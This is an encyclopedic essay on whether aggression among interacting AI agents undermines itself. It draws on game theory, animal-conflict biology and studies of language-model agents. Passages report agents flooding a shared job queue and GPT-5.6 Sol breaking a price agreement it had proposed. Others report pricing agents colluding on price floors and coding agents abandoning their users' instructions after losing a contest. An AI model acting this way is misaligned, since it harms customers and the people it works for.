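# Whether aggressive strategies among interacting AI agents undermine themselves

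## What it means for aggression to undermine itself

In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the system with programs that requested service 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

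An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a standing goal, and its actions change what it and others face next. Such agents now share markets, codebases and computing capacity, where one can gain, at least for a while, by harming its rivals or taking more than its share. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, covered such conduct long before AI agents existed, and it gives little support to the idea that aggression always corrects itself. Some aggressors lose by their aggression, some win, and others leave everyone worse off, including themselves, yet still have no reason to stop.

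An agent acting alone probably could not have escaped the effects of the flooded queue. If it had slowed its own requests while the rest kept polling, it would presumably have got even fewer jobs through.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

An agent's payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves its own aims. The best-known game in the field, the Prisoner's Dilemma, has only four possible payoffs. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, neither knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the agent that chooses the row, and the second is the payoff for the other agent.

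| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are conventional. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) also uses 5, 3 and 0 in ten-round games between language models.

Defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each agent therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two agents who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not, because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

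The game belongs to a wider family, the social dilemmas, in which greed or fear tempts each agent towards a choice that leaves all worse off if all make it. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, write the idea as a set of inequalities. Let *R* be the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection, *T* the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and *S* the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma when:

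- *R* > *P*
- *R* > *S*
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*
- *T* > *R* (greed), or *P* > *S* (fear), or both

The condition 2*R* > *T* + *S* rules out games in which two agents would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, taking turns earns each agent an average of 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 each earns from mutual cooperation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents have two motives to defect, greed and fear. Chicken and Stag Hunt each have only one. In Chicken, an agent gains by being aggressive towards one that yields, but a clash between two aggressive agents is the worst result for both, so the only motive is greed. In Stag Hunt, an agent gains nothing by betraying a cooperator, but it gets nothing if it cooperates alone, so the only motive is fear. The rows for Chicken and Stag Hunt use the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues.

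| Game | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | fear |

In a repeated game, the same agents play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. A strategy is therefore a plan for the whole series, and a single move may reveal little about it. Researchers who work with learning agents use the term "policy" for the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Leibo and colleagues argue that in games that go beyond a simple payoff table, cooperation and defection are properties of policies rather than of single acts, and that they come in degrees. To classify policies, researchers choose a measure, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those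 above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between have no label.

### Aggression and behaviour that resembles it

Aggression here means lowering another agent's payoff or ability to act in order to gain or keep an advantage. For example, in Gathering, a simulated game by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can fire a beam, and two hits remove a player from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

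Behaviour can meet this definition without being blameworthy. A shop that cuts its prices to draw customers from the shop next door meets it, even though the customers benefit. The definition requires both the damage and the purpose, and several kinds of behaviour that look like aggression lack one or the other.

Defection is the choice in a payoff table that tempts each agent but hurts all of them if they all make it. It need not involve an attack. In Wolfpack, another game by Leibo and colleagues, two wolves share a reward if both are close by when one catches the prey, and the uncooperative wolf just hunts alone. Defection can also mean breaking a deal. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, during which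 they could email each other under pseudonyms. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15. The drinks cost $1.50, and once the others had agreed, Sol dropped its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), who cites TechCrunch. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. Sol had defected from the agreement, and because the price cut worked by drawing customers away from the other two, it was also aggression.

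Over-appropriation means taking from a shared resource faster than it renews, and it doesn't require hostility. In the simulation in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents ran down a common energy reserve although none could see what the others withdrew.

Punishment can be the same move as aggression. An agent might defect for one round to lower the payoff of a partner that has just defected and so change its behavior, then go back to cooperating. An observer who sees only that round cannot tell the punishment from an unprovoked attack, which is one reason single moves are poor evidence of aggression.

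Exclusion cuts another agent off from a place or a resource, as when one of three coding agents with incompatible tasks locks the others' accounts. Exclusion is aggression if the agent does it to win. A system's owner who revokes a faulty program's permissions also excludes it, but this isn't aggression.

Spite is harming another agent at a loss to oneself and with nothing to gain. *neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy-like preferences in eight language models, includes choices that can reveal it. In one version, a model divides points between itself and a peer, and its options include 5 for itself and 7 for the peer, or 4 for itself and 1 for the peer. A model that picks the second option gives up one point to deny the peer six. This is spiteful if the model cares only about its own points, but if it wants to be ahead, it is aggression in the ordinary sense and requires only a small sacrifice.

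### Four senses of undermining itself

A strategy is individually self-defeating when it leaves the agent using it worse off, by the agent's own aims, than a less aggressive strategy it could have used. One example is constant defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that cooperates until it is first betrayed and then always defects. An agent that defects from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while an agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every round. Their totals are level at 6 after two rounds, but the defector is behind by 7 to 9 after three and by 14 to 30 after ten. The best plan against this partner over ten rounds is to cooperate for nine and defect in the tenth, for a total of 32. Early defection is therefore self-defeating here, but defecting in the last round raises the agent's total.

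Much of the precision in the current vocabulary of self-defeat comes from the philosopher Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit discusses the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's one supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible. He distinguishes two ways in which pursuing this aim might backfire. A person might pursue it badly, like someone who steals whenever it seems safe and is often caught. Or their disposition might make their life go worse even when every act is well judged. Parfit imagines a driver stranded in the desert who promises a stranger a large reward, payable at home, for a lift. The driver cannot lie convincingly and never acts against their own interest, so both of them can see that the driver would not pay once home, and the stranger drives on. The driver is left stranded because they are disposed to break the promise, even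 though none of their acts was a mistake.

Parfit sets the thief aside as uninteresting because the fault lies in the thief, not in the theory. Both cases matter when judging aggressive strategies. An agent can lose because it attacks at the wrong moment, or because others recognise it as an attacker and refuse to deal with it.

Parfit also argues that the Self-interest Theory cannot be *directly* self-defeating for one individual, because the act that is best for someone cannot leave them worse off than another available act would have. This does not rule out self-defeating aggression, since aggression is a means and can fail to achieve its aim.

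Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if all members of a group successfully follow it, the aims it gives to each will be worse achieved than if none had. By extension, a strategy is collectively self-defeating if it leaves all its users worse off than if none had used it, even if each gains by using it. The standard case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players get 1 if they defect but would have got 3 each if they had cooperated. Something close to this happened when Anthropic's agents played a repeated version of the game. Although they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

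According to Parfit, such cases arise in their simplest form when the agents have different aims, each one's success depends partly on what the others do, and no one's choice affects what the others choose. He doubts that the last condition often holds between two people, because one of them can usually respond later. In large groups it holds all the time. In his example, each commuter saves a little time by driving instead of taking the bus but slows a thousand others by a second or two, so they all arrive late every day.

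Agents that share a single aim cannot be collectively self-defeating in this way. If their acts together bring about the best outcome by that aim, none of them could have done better by acting otherwise, so reaching the best outcome never requires any of them to stop following the aim. They can still fail to coordinate, with each agent making the best response to the others while the group's result stays mediocre. Parfit counts this as a case where a theory gives too little direction, not one where it defeats itself. Giving every agent its own score to maximise is therefore one of the things that make collective self-defeat possible.

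A strategy can also be self-limiting, which means that it pays while rare and stops paying as it becomes common. Chicken shows how. Imagine a large population whose members meet at random, and let *p* be the share that is aggressive. An agent that yields earns 3 against another that yields and 1 against an aggressor, so on average it gets

3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*.

An aggressor earns 4 against an agent that yields and 0 against another aggressor:

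4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p*.

When aggressors are very rare, they earn about 4 and the others about 3, so aggression spreads. When three quarters of the population is aggressive, aggressors earn 1 and the others 1.5, so aggression declines. The two payoffs are equal when half the population is aggressive (*p* = 1/2). Aggression stops growing there but persists, and everyone averages 2, a third less than the 3 they would get if everyone yielded.

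Finally, a strategy may destroy the resource on which later payoffs depend. Suppose two agents draw on a store of 12 units, and whatever remains after each period doubles, up to a ceiling of 12. If each agent takes 3 units per period, the remaining 6 double to 12, and the agents can continue indefinitely. If each takes 6 in the first period, nothing remains to double. The agents who took 6 are ahead after one period, when the others have only 3 each. The totals are equal after two periods, and the agents who took 6 fall further behind in each period after that.

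This sense describes a mechanism, which can occur whether or not the other senses apply. A single agent with no rivals could also ruin the store by taking all 12 units when it could have taken 6 every period forever. An agent whose operator will switch it off after the first period loses nothing by emptying the store, because the later payoffs it destroys would have gone to someone else.

### Harm and instability are separate questions

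Aggression is harmful if it leads to a worse outcome than another possible one, and unstable if an agent would gain by being the only one to give it up. It can be either, both or neither, and the three small games above include an example of each combination.

| Pattern | Payoff to each | Payoff to one agent that switches alone | Harmful to the agents? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
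| Both aggressive in Chicken | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | no | no |
| Both cooperate in Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | no | yes |

Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is collectively self-defeating, since both agents would do better if both cooperated. It is still an equilibrium, because an agent that stops defecting alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. A clash in Chicken is even worse for the two agents but far less durable, because whichever backs down first gains by it. The damage a pattern of behavior does is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

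Parfit rejects the claim that collective self-defeat shows that the agents are reasoning badly. He imagines a group of altruists who face the same dilemmas, all make the generous choice, and end up better off even in self-interested terms. A self-interested critic can answer that each altruist would have done better still by making the selfish choice, and that they are simply lucky to have generous neighbours. The altruists reply that although each does worse, together they do better. Parfit thinks both are right. He calls such cases "Each-We Dilemmas" and concludes that the Self-interest Theory, as a theory of individual rationality, does not fail in its own terms when it is only collectively self-defeating.

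Aggression would fail as a code for everybody. Parfit points out that self-interested people choosing what conduct to teach in schools would vote against teaching self-interest. Similarly, a developer whose rules govern every agent in a market is choosing a code for all of them, and mutual defection would plainly be a mistake. But a company that sends one agent into a market full of strangers' agents is choosing only for that agent, and defection may be the right choice.

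Some evidence suggests that populations of language-model strategies can settle in the bad equilibrium. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had three models write strategies for three social dilemmas, under instructions to take either a collective or a selfish attitude. It then simulated cultural evolution, which changed the mix of strategies. In larger groups, the populations converged on equilibria with low welfare in which selfish strategies dominated. Once present in these groups, selfish strategies did not die out from the harm they caused. The result doesn't measure how selfish the models are by default, since the prompts asked for selfishness in half the cases.

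The distinction between individual and collective self-defeat also matters to a wider worry about AI. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, an entry in a wiki on risks to humanity's survival, sets out the argument that advanced AI will create or worsen situations in which interacting agents are compelled to bring about outcomes against their own interests, such as arms races. In one of its examples, a firm would like to use a safer but more expensive pesticide, but knows that a competitor using the cheaper one would take its customers. The argument depends on the harm being stable. If destructive competition were individually self-defeating, firms and agents would each have a reason to stop, and the worry would shrink. Collective self-defeat gives them no such individual reason. AI Impacts also records two objections, which dispute the size and direction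 of the effect but not the logic of the trap. It knows of no case in which dynamics of this kind clearly reach an existential scale, and AI might improve them instead, for instance by giving rivals in an arms race better information about who is ahead, since racing is partly driven by uncertainty about who will win.

### What a verdict has to specify

"Aggression undermines itself" is an incomplete sentence until it names an alternative, a set of aims and a period.

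The alternative to aggression must be one that somebody can choose. In Chicken, aggression is a mistake against another aggressor, where it brings 0 and yielding would bring 1, but not against an agent that yields, where it brings 4 instead of 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose opponent defects can choose only between 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The common comparison between the 1 from mutual defection and the 3 from mutual cooperation is fair only for the pair, or for someone who can direct or bind both agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion of their energy reserve self-defeating because calculations showed that the same agents could have sustained the same reserve.

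It is often harder to settle whose aims count. A price war is collectively self-defeating for sellers but very good for buyers. When Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and gave them a private channel, they had agreed on price floors by the third round, and one had already written that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". The agreement was sensible for the sellers, but an aggressive seller who broke the floor would have been more useful to customers. Peace among agents can also go against the wishes of the people they work for. In some of Anthropic's coding runs, the agents that lost a contest conceded gracefully and so abandoned their users' instructions.

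Parfit notes that we must always ask whether a theory is self-defeating for certain people "during certain periods". He also describes Intertemporal Dilemmas, in which someone does what best serves their present aims at each moment and, as a result, achieves less at every moment. His example is untidiness. At any time he does best by not wasting energy on tidying up, but the mess then hinders him at all later times.

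Models of learning agents handle this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ, that says how much an agent values the next period relative to this one. The long-term payoff is the sum

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one period later, and so on. In the example of the store, taking 3 units in every period is worth 3/(1 − γ), and taking 6 units once is worth 6. Patience wins if γ is above 1/2 and greed wins if it is below, although nothing about the store has changed. Leibo and colleagues used a default of 0.99 per time step, which sounds very patient. Over 100 steps it reduces a reward to about 37 per cent of its present value, and their games lasted 1,000 steps.

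An agent that ruins its rivals and itself but finishes first is a hard test for these requirements. The full set of options in the *neuralFOMO* example includes a small-scale version of this case.

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead over peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

An agent that picks D ends with a negative score, pushes its peer's score much lower, and wins by the widest possible margin. D is individually self-defeating if the agent aims to collect points, since A would have brought six more. D does achieve the aim of finishing first, but so does B, which leaves the agent with five more points than D. D is therefore still a mistake for an agent that wants to win and also cares a little about points. It is the right choice only for an agent that values nothing but the size of its lead, and for that agent it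 is not self-defeating.

Aggression cannot be collectively self-defeating for two agents who both value only their lead over the other. Whatever lead one gains, the other loses, so no outcome can be worse for both of them than another. They may destroy everything in reach without either regretting the contest, though their owners may well regret it if the points were money.

Measuring over a longer period can change the conclusion again, in either direction. Suppose the peer drops out after its heavy loss and the survivor, now without competition, can earn 7 points a round instead of 5. Choosing the ruinous attack, D, over A left the survivor 6 points worse off, but it gains 2 extra points in each later round and makes up the loss after three more rounds. If instead a balance below zero eliminates an agent, both are out after the first round, and a third agent that had stayed out of the fight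 and ended on 3 points would have beaten them both.

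## How the cost of fighting limits aggression

In Chicken, the harm from a clash stops aggression from spreading to everyone. Biologists studied how harmful a clash must be to have this effect, because many animals fight with surprising restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) argued that restraint must also benefit the animal that shows it, because natural selection acts mostly on individuals. They were objecting to the usual explanation, that all-out fighting would endanger the species.

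In "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for winning, a loss of 100 for serious injury, smaller losses for scratches, and small gains for saving time. "Hawk", which always used dangerous tactics, averaged 80 against "Mouse", which fled from danger, but −19.5 against another Hawk. All-out fighting was therefore unstable, because a lone Mouse among Hawks averaged 19.5, more than the Hawks scored against each other.

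### The prize and the injury

The Hawk–Dove game reduces this to two strategies. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a dove makes a show of strength but retreats if its opponent attacks. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives the payoffs in terms of the prize's value, *V*, and the cost of injury, here written *C*. Each cell shows the average payoff to the agent that chooses the row.

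| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| **Dove** | 0 | *V*/2 |

Two hawks are equally strong, so each has an even chance of winning *V* or losing *C*. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two doves each have an even chance of getting the prize, and neither is injured.

Suppose that agents meet at random and that a share *p* of them are hawks. The average payoffs are:

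- hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*
- dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

A hawk's expected payoff minus a dove's is (*V* − *pC*)/2. Hawks therefore do better than doves when *pC* is less than *V* and worse when it is greater. If the harm from an injury (*C*) is greater than the value of the prize (*V*), the two do equally well when the proportion of hawks, *p*, is *V*/*C*.

With a prize worth 4 and an injury that subtracts 10, the stable share of hawks is 40 per cent. A hawk meets another hawk 40 per cent of the time, averaging −3, and otherwise meets a dove and takes the full 4, so it earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2. A dove gets nothing against hawks and averages 2 against other doves, so it also earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Aggression is self-limiting here, but each agent still earns 40 per cent less than the 2 it would earn if all were doves.

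The same result holds if every agent fights with probability 0.4. This mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable. A rare alternative that fights with some other probability *q* does only as well as the mixed strategy against opponents who use the mixed strategy. Against opponents who use the alternative, the mixed strategy earns *C*(*V*/*C* − *q*)²/2 more than the alternative does. This difference is positive for every *q* other than *V*/*C*, so the alternative earns less on average once it sometimes meets copies of itself.

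This argument doesn't depend on genes. As *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) points out, agents need only have strategies, and agents that learn by reinforcement become more likely to repeat a strategy the better its results. However, whether the population settles at the stable share of hawks depends on how many agents switch at once. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) shows that slightly above that share, being a dove is strictly better. If a few agents switch at a time, the population returns to 40 per cent hawks. But thousands of agents reacting at once to the same news could all become doves and then all have reason to become hawks.

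### Why cheap fights persist

If the prize stays at 4 but the cost of injury falls to 2, a hawk earns 1 on average against another hawk, while a dove that retreats earns 0. Hawks then do better than doves however many hawks there are, so the only stable population consists entirely of hawks. Each hawk earns 1, although each would earn 2 if all were doves. The payoffs are in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma (4 for attacking a dove, 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for a fight and 0 for giving way), and aggression is collectively self-defeating in the same way.

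The loss to the population has a simple formula. Somebody always gets the prize, so without injuries the average payoff would be *V*/2. A share *p*² of encounters are fights between hawks, and each costs one of the two agents *C*, or *C*/2 per agent. The average loss is therefore *p*²*C*/2. When *C* is below *V*, everyone is a hawk and the loss is *C*/2. When *C* is above *V*, the share of hawks is *V*/*C* and the loss is *V*²/2*C*. These are the results for a prize of 4:

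| Cost of injury | Share of hawks | Encounters that become fights | Average payoff | Loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 50% | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The loss from fighting peaks when the cost of injury equals the value of the prize, at which point it cancels out the prize's whole value. Below that point, a higher cost makes each fight worse without preventing any. Above it, doubling the cost halves the share of hawks, which cuts the number of fights to a quarter and halves the total loss. Making fights somewhat more painful can therefore leave a population worse off, unless the increase takes the cost well past the value of the prize. For example, if the prize is worth 4, raising the cost from 2 to 8 prevents three quarters of the fights but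 leaves the average payoff at 1.

Danger deters an agent from attacking only if attacking exposes it to that danger and retreating is a tolerable alternative. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, a dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. They note that raising this to 90 per cent would make Hawk stable, because whoever struck first would usually win. Hawk would also become the best strategy if retreating unhurt were as bad as being seriously injured, as it might be for an animal with only one chance to mate.

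Language models differ widely in how they play Chicken. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) paired ten open-weight models in single-round games and ran each pairing 300 times. Granite4.1 8B took the aggressive option in 96 per cent of rounds and had the lowest score, 69.6 out of 100. The 3B and 30B versions of the same model never took it and had the two highest scores, 87.5 and 87.3. Aggression lowered the aggressor's own score against these opponents, though it would have raised it against opponents that always yielded.

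The results also changed with the game. Llama3.3 70B scored only 69.9 in Chicken but ranked first in Cournot Duopoly, a game in which two firms choose how much to produce. The Llama models competed aggressively there. Aggressive play in one game is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will do well in another.

### Contests of waiting

In Hawk–Dove, the cost of a fight is fixed in advance, but in other contests it grows for as long as both sides hold out. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) analysed the simplest case, the war of attrition. Two contestants compete for a prize worth *V*, their costs rise at the same rate while they wait, and the one that stays longer wins. The contest ends when the loser leaves, so both bear the same cost.

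No fixed waiting time is stable. If everyone is prepared to spend 1, a contestant prepared to spend 1.1 wins every time. This pushes waiting times up, but once everyone is prepared to spend more than *V*/2, contestants lose more on average than they gain, and one that leaves immediately does better.

The stable strategy is to make one's departure unpredictable, with a constant chance of 1/*V* of leaving for each small unit of cost. The amount *x* that a contestant is prepared to spend then follows the exponential distribution

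*p*(*x*) = (1/*V*)e^(−*x*/*V*).

Most contestants leave fairly early and a few hold out for a very long time. Against an opponent drawn from this population, spending a further small amount *d* brings a *d*/*V* chance of winning *V*, which is worth exactly *d*. Holding out longer therefore has the same average payoff as leaving at once, which is zero.

In a symmetric war of attrition over a prize worth 4, each contestant spends 2 on average, so together they spend the prize's full value. The contestants' own choices always lead to this result, whereas in Hawk–Dove it occurs only when the harm from injury equals the value of the prize.

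Maynard Smith defines *V* as the advantage of winning over losing. If the prize is food, *V* is the energy the loser must spend to find another item, not the energy in the food itself, so the winner need not starve even if the payoff is zero. The contest is still wasteful, and the group would do best if all its members left after a very short random time. Announcing their intentions doesn't solve the problem if contestants lose nothing by announcing, since every contestant would announce that it will never leave.

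The waste comes from the symmetry between the contestants. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) show that the war of attrition also has a continuum of asymmetric equilibria, in which the two contestants behave differently. At the extreme, one is prepared to spend more than the prize is worth and the other leaves immediately, so neither spends anything. To reach such an outcome without a contest, the contestants need some way to tell which of them should leave.

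### Settling contests by ownership

Prior ownership can settle a contest without a fight, even if owners are no stronger than intruders and value the prize no more. Suppose that agents fight when they are the owner and retreat when they are the intruder, a strategy biologists call Bourgeois. If each agent is the owner half the time, it gets *V* in half its contests and nothing in the rest, an average of *V*/2. Nobody fights, so the population avoids all the losses that hawks would incur from fighting.

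The convention's stability again depends on how harmful fights are. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 10, an intruder that attacks an owner averages −3, while one that retreats gets 0, so the convention is stable. Everyone then averages 2, compared with 1.2 in a mixture of hawks and doves. If an injury subtracts only 2, an intruder averages 1 by attacking, and the convention is no longer stable. In this model, ownership can prevent fights when injuries are serious, but it fails when they are minor, which is when hawks would take over completely without it.

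The rule that intruders give way to owners is arbitrary. A population in which owners always give way to intruders would also avoid fights, and an agent that broke this rule would suffer in the same way. Either rule works only if both sides agree on which of them is the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Gilbert with male swallowtail butterflies, which compete for hilltops where females come to mate. A strange male normally retreats when the occupant challenges it. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark in between. After two weeks he released both there on the same day, and they fought a long and damaging contest. Each had been the owner, so ownership could not determine which male should retreat.

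Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish confusion about which contestant a cue favors from a cue that predicts fights badly. Rams could settle disputes by horn size even if the ram with bigger horns often lost real fights, as long as both could see whose horns were bigger. If each thought its own were bigger, they would fight. Two software agents with conflicting records of which one had reserved a machine would be in the same position, even if the reservation rule were clear.

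A convention of respecting ownership can also break down because agents follow it. Grafen (1987) points out in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that *V* and *C* depend on what the rest of the population does. If everyone respects ownership, a territory is worth more because whoever wins it is likely to keep it. And if animals can breed only on a territory and vacant ones are rare, an intruder that keeps retreating will probably never breed, so the effective cost of being injured or even killed in a fight falls towards zero. Grafen calls this the desperado effect.

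The effect depends on whether the rule creates permanent losers. Grafen argues that adult size is a poor basis for a convention because the smallest animal would always have to give way. A rule that favours older animals is safer, since the young can expect their turn and would risk losing it by fighting. By the same reasoning, a queue that eventually serves every AI agent should be easier to maintain than one that always serves the same few.

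*From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) models territorial contests in which fights kill some contestants, deaths open up territories, and animals without a territory can wait for a vacancy. More fighting leaves fewer rivals waiting, so an intruder may do better to wait as others become more aggressive. Owners have no such reason to give way, because a territory with fewer challengers is worth more to them.

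Kokko and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random sets of death rates, injury risks and encounter rates, starting each time from a population that always fought. In 398 cases the fighting continued unchanged. In 592, intruders came to respect ownership at least some of the time, while owners always defended their territories. Only 10 populations adopted the reverse rule, with owners giving way. These figures describe the sampled settings, not how often each pattern occurs in nature. The desperado effect can keep a population fighting, but respect for ownership can still evolve, and it has an advantage over the reverse rule even when owners are no stronger than intruders.

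### When aggressors choose their opponents

The stable share *V*/*C* is derived for agents that meet at random, but agents that face the same opponent repeatedly can settle into fixed roles. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid from symmetric starting positions without colliding. Each agent earned a reward for reaching the far side and received a large penalty for a collision and a small one for each step of delay. One learned to go straight to its target, and the other learned to wait or step aside. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the aggressive one.

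*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports the same split between two simple learners in Chicken, where small differences in their starting parameters decide which one always yields. Fixed roles avoid the clash but can still lower the average payoff. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, the pair averages 2.5, compared with 3 under mutual restraint. In Hawk–Dove, the average stays at *V*/2, but one agent gets everything. A learner that accounts for how its opponent learns can also steer it into the yielding role instead of leaving the roles to chance.

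The cost of fighting may no longer limit aggression if agents can choose whom they meet. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018), simulated agents learned both how to behave in Hawk–Dove and which partners to visit. In one possible outcome, a single agent became a dove and all the others became hawks that visited only the dove, so the hawks stopped fighting one another.

A change to the earlier example shows why this matters. The prize is still 4, the injury cost 10 and the share of hawks 40 per cent, but hawks now avoid one another so well that only 10 per cent of their encounters are with other hawks. Their average payoff rises from 1.2 to 3.3. Doves now meet hawks in 60 per cent of their encounters, and their payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The population's average payoff rises to 1.8 because there are fewer injuries. Aggression is now less wasteful overall but does more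 harm to doves, and hawks benefit from continuing it.

In *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*, Scheutz tested a similar change in a simulated world where agents searched for food, fought over it and copied themselves when they had enough energy. A fight was a series of rounds in which each side chose to stay or leave. Staying used 50 units of energy per round, leaving used 350, and the food provided 800. Two agents that always stayed therefore fought until one ran out of energy. In each run, 25 agents of one kind competed with 25 of another for 10,000 time steps, and Scheutz averaged the number of survivors over 40 runs.

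When agents neither sought out nor avoided one another, the always-aggressive kind did worst and had no survivors against any other kind. The agents that did best compared their willingness to fight, let the less willing one leave at once, and adjusted so that wins and losses evened out over time. This is what one would expect if aggression undermined itself.

Scheutz then changed how the aggressive agents moved but kept their fighting rule. With a mild tendency to steer away from their own kind, some survived against each of the five kinds of opponent in the new test. Doubling that tendency let them beat all five, and even the previous winners had only a few survivors in some runs. The aggressive agents still attacked everyone they met, but they now met mostly opponents that would back down. Timid agents given the same tendency improved much less and outperformed only one of the five kinds.

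The comparison was uneven, because Scheutz gave only the aggressive agents a way to choose their encounters. Opponents that could recognise and avoid aggressors might have done better. The aggressors' advantage also depended on having enough space to avoid one another and other kinds of agents to exploit. As they multiplied, there were fewer agents left to take food from, and Scheutz notes that in a crowded enough world they would be forced to fight one another again.

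## Retaliation and extortion in repeated play

The aggressive agents in Scheutz's simulation did well because they could avoid one another and keep finding opponents that backed down. An agent that must deal repeatedly with the same partner cannot switch to an easier opponent, and its partner can retaliate in the next round. Retaliation can make aggression unprofitable even when a clash injures nobody, and it requires no contract or mediator. It works only if the attacker gives enough weight to future rounds.

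### How much the future has to count

Suppose that two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One of them plays Grim Trigger, the unforgiving strategy from the earlier ten-round example, which never cooperates again after a defection. The other has a discount factor of γ. If it always cooperates, it gets

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

If it always defects, it gets 5 once and 1 from then on:

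5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Cooperation is worth more than defection when γ is above 1/2. Defecting gains 2 points now but loses 2 points in every later round. The later rounds have a combined weight of γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 1/2. With other payoffs, the threshold is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). An attacker gains nothing by delaying its first defection, because it faces the same choice in every round until then.

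A more forgiving retaliator is easier to exploit. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so an attacker can defect once, cooperate while its partner retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. The attacker earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, which is a gain if the discount factor γ is below 2/3. An agent with a γ of 0.6 would therefore do best to cooperate with Grim Trigger but exploit Tit for Tat.

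The same arithmetic applies to games that could end after any round. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, a payoff in the next round is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now, as with a discount factor of 0.9. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this chance in tournaments between language models and ten classic strategies, including Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat. Each tournament began with two copies of every player, 24 in all, and ran for five phases. After each phase, high-scoring players could gain copies at the expense of the rest. The models chose every move themselves and knew how likely the match was to end.

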